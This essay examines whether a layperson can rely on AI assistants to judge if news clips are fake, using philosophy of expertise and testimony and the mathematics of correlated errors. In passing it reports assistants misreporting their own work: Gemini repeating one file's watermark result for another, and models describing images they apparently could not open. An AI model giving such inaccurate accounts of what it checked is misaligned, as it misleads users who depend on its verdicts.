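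Some checks require no expertise, only that someone has looked. Hardwig, for example, would take a petrol station attendant's word that his oil level was fine. A watermark check is similar, and Ana could reasonably accept the result if she knew the assistant had run it on her file. In July 2026, however, Gemini repeated one file's result for the next file instead of reporting that file's own result.

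Hardwig also assumes that the expert is better at the task than the layperson, and says that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's. That assumption is safe for heart specialists but not for AI assistants judging crisis videos, since the best assistant did no better than students.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Hardwig called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought laypeople could often do better, and listed five kinds of evidence that might help someone choose between two experts who disagree.

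| Evidence | What would help with the clip | What Ana has |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Reasons from both sides | The assistant's reasons only |
| Agreement from other experts | Checkers who looked at the clip separately | None |
| Appraisals by people who know the field | A test of this version on similar clips | Perhaps a test of another version |
| Interests and biases | Who gains from the verdict | The owner's name |
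| Track record | Past verdicts compared with what came out later | A few memories |

Ana has no independent agreement at all, and only part of the rest. Her brother and her colleague disagree, and neither is an expert.

She also can't watch experts argue with each other. Goldman says that if one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, that is some sign of who knows more, even to a listener who can't follow the details. Ana could ask the assistant to argue the opposite case, but the same system would then supply both sides. Goldman gives little weight to quick, smooth replies even from people, because coached witnesses give them too. An assistant's replies are nearly always quick and smooth, so Ana can't use those qualities to judge how much it knows.

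The assistant's reasons are still useful if they include something Ana can check. Goldman calls statements that only experts can assess "esoteric" and the others "exoteric". The claim that the smoke disperses naturally is esoteric for Ana, but the claim that a news site published the clip on Tuesday is exoteric, because she can open the page.

She can also test whether the assistant has seen the clip at all by asking what colour the crane is, though a right answer wouldn't show that the assistant can recognise a fake. In Full Fact's trial, some models described pictures they had probably been unable to open. Goldman imagines a similar case, in which you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You would normally believe the description, but not after opening your eyes and finding that the speaker was wearing a blindfold.

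A verifier's interests are often easier to discover than its competence, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Ana can find out who owns the assistant and be more careful if the clip concerns the owner's products or political allies, but she can't find out whether somebody has changed its instructions this week, as happened with Grok in May 2025.

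Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. Today only astronomers can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, only a specialist could say tonight whether Ana's clip is real, but if someone finds the original next week, anyone will be able to see whether the assistant was right.

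Few people keep such a record, and a short one is weak evidence of reliability. An assistant that is right 60% of the time has about a 38% chance of getting at least seven out of ten verdicts right. Goldman's examples of convincing success are tasks with very many possible answers, such as picking the right medicine out of tens of thousands, whereas "real or fake" has only two. Asking for the place, date and photographer, as the Tow Center did, is a much better test, because hardly anyone gets all three right by luck.

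Model updates make the track record even less useful. Goldman allows a proven expert's record to count partly in favour of people the expert has trained. Giving a new model credit for the record of an older model from the same company is riskier, as GPT-5's results on Bellingcat's holiday photos showed.

Published tests could fill much of this gap, since researchers can run one system on thousands of clips already known to be real or fake. Ana would then be relying on the researchers, which Hardwig would say only extends her dependence. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, expressing doubt that Goldman's approach can reliably take a layperson from uncertainty to a better justified judgment.

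### An authority or an instrument

Hardwig and Goldman were writing about human experts. Hardwig's expert has carried out a sustained inquiry, while Goldman's has many true beliefs and the skill to answer new questions with them. It is unclear whether a language model has beliefs at all. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes recent definitions that treat an expert as whoever serves a certain social function. A machine could qualify under these definitions, but only for tasks that it does well. GPT-5.6-sol might count as an expert on portraits, at least for people in their sixties, but GPT-5.5 would not count as one on crisis videos.

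Another dispute is whether "trust" is the right word. *Is anybody in there?*, which uses Google Search as its example, argues that current AI lacks the moral autonomy that trustworthiness requires. People may trust it anyway because they perceive such autonomy in it, and they then assess its answers less critically. The philosopher Donati argues that trust in autonomous systems differs from trust between people but is not simply misplaced, because our dealings with these systems are morally more complex than reliance on an inanimate object.

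The label matters less to Ana than what it would entitle her to expect. A human expert can lose a reputation over a bad answer, while a good instrument has a known margin of error and gives consistent readings. A chat assistant currently offers neither safeguard. Its makers seldom publish error rates for its verdicts, and its answer can depend on how she words the question. It is better suited to finding sources she can judge for herself.

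In practice, people rarely go through such considerations before they act. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes a form of trust in which people stop questioning what they rely on. A climber who trusts a rope stops thinking about whether it will hold. People trust the ground they walk on in the same way, and because their time and attention are limited, they have to trust a great many other things like this too. In a 2021 essay for the New Statesman, Nguyen compares such trust to an open pipeline into the mind, which is very efficient but also dangerous.

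Nguyen distinguishes this from mere reliance. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step, but examines it first. Ana can rely on an assistant in the same way, and she can usually predict which answers she needs to check. Its answers are mostly reliable for a clip that fact-checkers dealt with years ago, but much less so for a clip of an attack that happened an hour ago. The assistant may sound equally sure about both, so she has to keep the difference in mind.

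The philosopher Sanford Goldberg suggests that when we feel betrayed by a device, we really feel betrayed by the people who made it. Nguyen replies that a climber deciding whether to use an old rope cares about what that rope has been through, not about the manufacturer's intentions. Even the people who build machine learning systems often don't understand how those systems work. So Ana may think well of Google and still have good reason to doubt Gemini's verdict on her clip.

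### When a recording needs a witness

Not long ago, the clip would have settled the argument between Ana's brother and her colleague. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings keep testimony honest. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, denied having sexually harassed a reporter. The reporter then released an audio recording, and Fukuda soon had to resign. Rini thinks recordings have an even more important effect on people who are never exposed, because anyone who speaks about a public event knows that a recording may exist and so has a reason to be truthful and careful.

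Rini worries more that people will stop accepting genuine recordings than that they will believe fakes. A recording would then be only as trustworthy as the person who supplied it, like a painting, and could no longer settle a dispute between witnesses. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Rini described this as falling down one ledge at a time. When Photoshop made photographs less reliable as evidence, people could fall back on video, but they may have nothing to fall back on after video.

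To keep witnesses honest, an AI verifier would have to confirm genuine recordings and reject fakes, and people would have to expect this of it. If it often makes either kind of error, a liar has little reason to be careful. Suppose an official lies about a meeting, a genuine recording emerges, and everyone consults the same assistant. If the assistant calls 28% of genuine clips fake, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with crisis footage, the official has a better than one-in-four chance that it will reject the recording. If it calls nearly everything real, as GPT-5.5 did, the official can fairly object that it would have said the same about a fake.

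We can use a tape to correct witnesses because its contents don't depend on what they say. An assistant that searches for reports of the event relies on what people say, so it can't fully replace the tape. A signed record from the camera would come closer to replacing it. Rini also doubts detection technology because forgers adapt to it and corrections rarely reach as many people as the fakes do.

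Even a correct belief may not be knowledge in these conditions. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* argues that deepfakes make our true beliefs from online videos "unsafe", meaning we could easily have formed the same belief from a fake. An assistant's verdict would make Ana's belief safe only if the assistant could not easily have said the same about a fake. Grok correctly told some people that the airport video was fabricated, but they might have got the opposite answer a minute later.

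In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) replies that recordings never had the independent standing that Rini gives them. We trust a press photograph because photojournalists work under shared rules and punish those who break them. An instrument's reliability likewise depends on how people design, operate and maintain it.

In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert faked pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, a revolutionary government. He combined views of real streets with posed actors and pasted on the heads of Commune members. Film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish-American War of 1898, and American newspapers routinely altered photographs in the same period. The practice declined after press photographers built a professional identity around truthfulness and turned "faker" into an insult.

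Images can mislead many people without anyone intending to deceive. Until the 1980s, manufacturers set up colour film to reproduce white skin accurately, so photographs misrepresented people with darker skin. A single design choice affected all of those pictures. A widely used assistant could have an equally widespread flaw.

Habgood-Coote thinks deepfakes make recordings somewhat less reliable but don't change the kind of trust involved. This seems right about the past but only moderately reassuring about assistants. Photojournalism became more trustworthy because photojournalists could lose their standing. The equivalent for an assistant would be published error rates, a public record of its verdicts and a duty to correct the wrong ones, and companies currently offer little of this. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, also thinks Rini overstates the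 danger. Sorell argues that deepfakes can do major harm only under particular conditions where sophisticated mass media exist. That is a reason to keep such media strong.

Habgood-Coote also suggests that testimony may never have depended on recordings, and that people may always have checked different sources against one another. If so, Ana needs several sources she can compare, not an infallible verifier. Comparing them won't reveal a mistake that they all make.

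### Eleven people, one assistant

Suppose Ana and ten friends each judge the clip separately, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98.8% of the time. Now suppose all eleven ask one assistant, which is also right 80% of the time and gives them all the same answer. Their majority will be right only 80% of the time, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single answer from the assistant.

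Goldman makes the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let X be the assistant's verdict that the clip is real, and Y the same verdict from Ana's brother. Her odds that the clip is real, after hearing both, are:

odds before × [P(X if real) / P(X if fake)] × [P(Y if X and real) / P(Y if X and fake)]

Suppose the assistant calls 80% of genuine clips and 20% of fakes real. The first bracket is then 4, which raises Ana's probability that the clip is genuine from 50% to 80%. If her brother examined the clip independently and is equally accurate, the second bracket is also 4, and her probability rises to 94%. If he merely repeats the assistant's verdict, the second bracket is 1 and her probability stays at 80%. It also stays at 80% if he repeats the verdict only four times in five, as long as he is equally likely to repeat it whether it is right or wrong.

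According to Goldman, a second opinion is useful if the person reached it independently or critically examined the first opinion. If Ana's brother got his answer from the same assistant but then compared the harbour with a map, his agreement is still useful.

Most real groups fall between full independence and pure copying. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation r, then n judges are worth this many independent ones:

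effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For eleven judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent judges is 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) = 1.83. Adding more judges would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here.

The formula compares how much the average of the judgments varies, so it doesn't directly measure how often a majority will be right, which depends on how the judges share errors. The last column of the table uses a simple model in which all eleven judges share one judgment with probability r and otherwise judge independently.

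| Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 97.0% |
| 0.3 | 2.75 | 93.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 89.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% |

If Ana asks a different company's assistant, it may repeat the first one's mistake, because language models get many of the same things wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Each of these had nine wrong answers. If the models had picked among them at random, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of the models. Instead, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. Chance can't explain this much agreement, though a few of these cases could be mistakes in the answer key.

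*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and also higher between models that were individually more accurate. As assistants improve, they may have a growing share of their remaining mistakes in common, so a second assistant would add less than its own accuracy suggests.

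A real-or-fake verdict can be wrong in only one way, so the question for pictures and clips is whether assistants miss the same fakes. The still-image study by Yu, Zhang and colleagues allows a rough estimate. Its eight general-purpose models had an average balanced accuracy of 73%, so they missed at most 54% of the fakes on average, even if they never flagged a genuine picture. If their misses had been independent, at most about 120 of the 600 fakes would have been accepted by six or more models. The actual number was 220. Some fakes are probably hard for every assistant, but that doesn't make a second one any more useful on them.

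### The case for a central verifier

People relied on a few central sources long before chatbots. News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press supply the same pictures and captions to newspapers around the world, so one wrong caption can appear in many of them. Even so, few people think it unreasonable to trust an agency photograph.

But an agency usually has a photographer at the scene, whose name appears with the picture. Rival agencies send their own photographers, so their errors are at least partly independent. Many people depend on assistants as they do on agencies, but assistants have nobody at the scene. Different companies' assistants also learn from overlapping material and search much the same web, so their errors are probably less independent than those of agencies.

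The owner of a central system can correct it once for everybody. When Google fixed the fault in Gemini's watermark check, all its users benefited, whereas nobody could retrain millions of people to spot fakes. A fix doesn't help those who have already acted on a wrong verdict, though a company with records of their questions could in principle notify them. A central system is also easier to test, because one measurement of its error rate applies to everyone who uses the same version. But forgers gain more by fooling a verifier that everyone trusts.

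Relying on an assistant also has to be compared with a realistic alternative, since people judge poorly on their own. Suppose eleven people are each right about 66% of the time, roughly the students' score on crisis videos. If they all followed an assistant that is right 80% of the time, each would become more accurate, but their majority verdict would also be right only 80% of the time. Without the assistant, the majority would be right 87% of the time if their errors were independent.

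The group can lose this advantage because the same clips fool many people. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, their majority would be right about 81% of the time under the simple model above, almost the same as the assistant. The case against a central verifier therefore depends a good deal on how independently people would judge without one, which nobody seems to have measured for clips in the news.

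Whether it is reasonable to rely on one verifier also depends on whether anyone combines the judgments. If Ana is deciding alone whether to believe the clip, she doesn't benefit from other people judging it independently, and she should use the best single judge she can find. A newsroom or Community Notes combines many people's judgments, so it loses more if everyone consults the same assistant first. Contributors would do better to record their own views before looking at the assistant's answer.

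Ana can reasonably rely on one assistant if it judges this kind of clip better than she does and a mistake would do little harm, or if it leads her to evidence she can check. A bare verdict of "real" on an hour-old clip she wants to send to hundreds of people meets neither condition.

Independent viewers are also useful because one of them may catch an error that most others miss. Someone who knows the port in a clip, for example, may notice that it has no crane like the one shown, and can then correct everyone else. But that person has to look closely, and has less reason to if an assistant has already said the clip is genuine.

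If Ana wants a second opinion, it should therefore come from a source that is likely to make different mistakes. By the formula, two judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth 1.25 independent ones, while two with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 1.8. These correlations are invented, but the real one is probably closer to 0.6 for a second assistant and closer to 0.1 for a map or a cousin who lives near the port.
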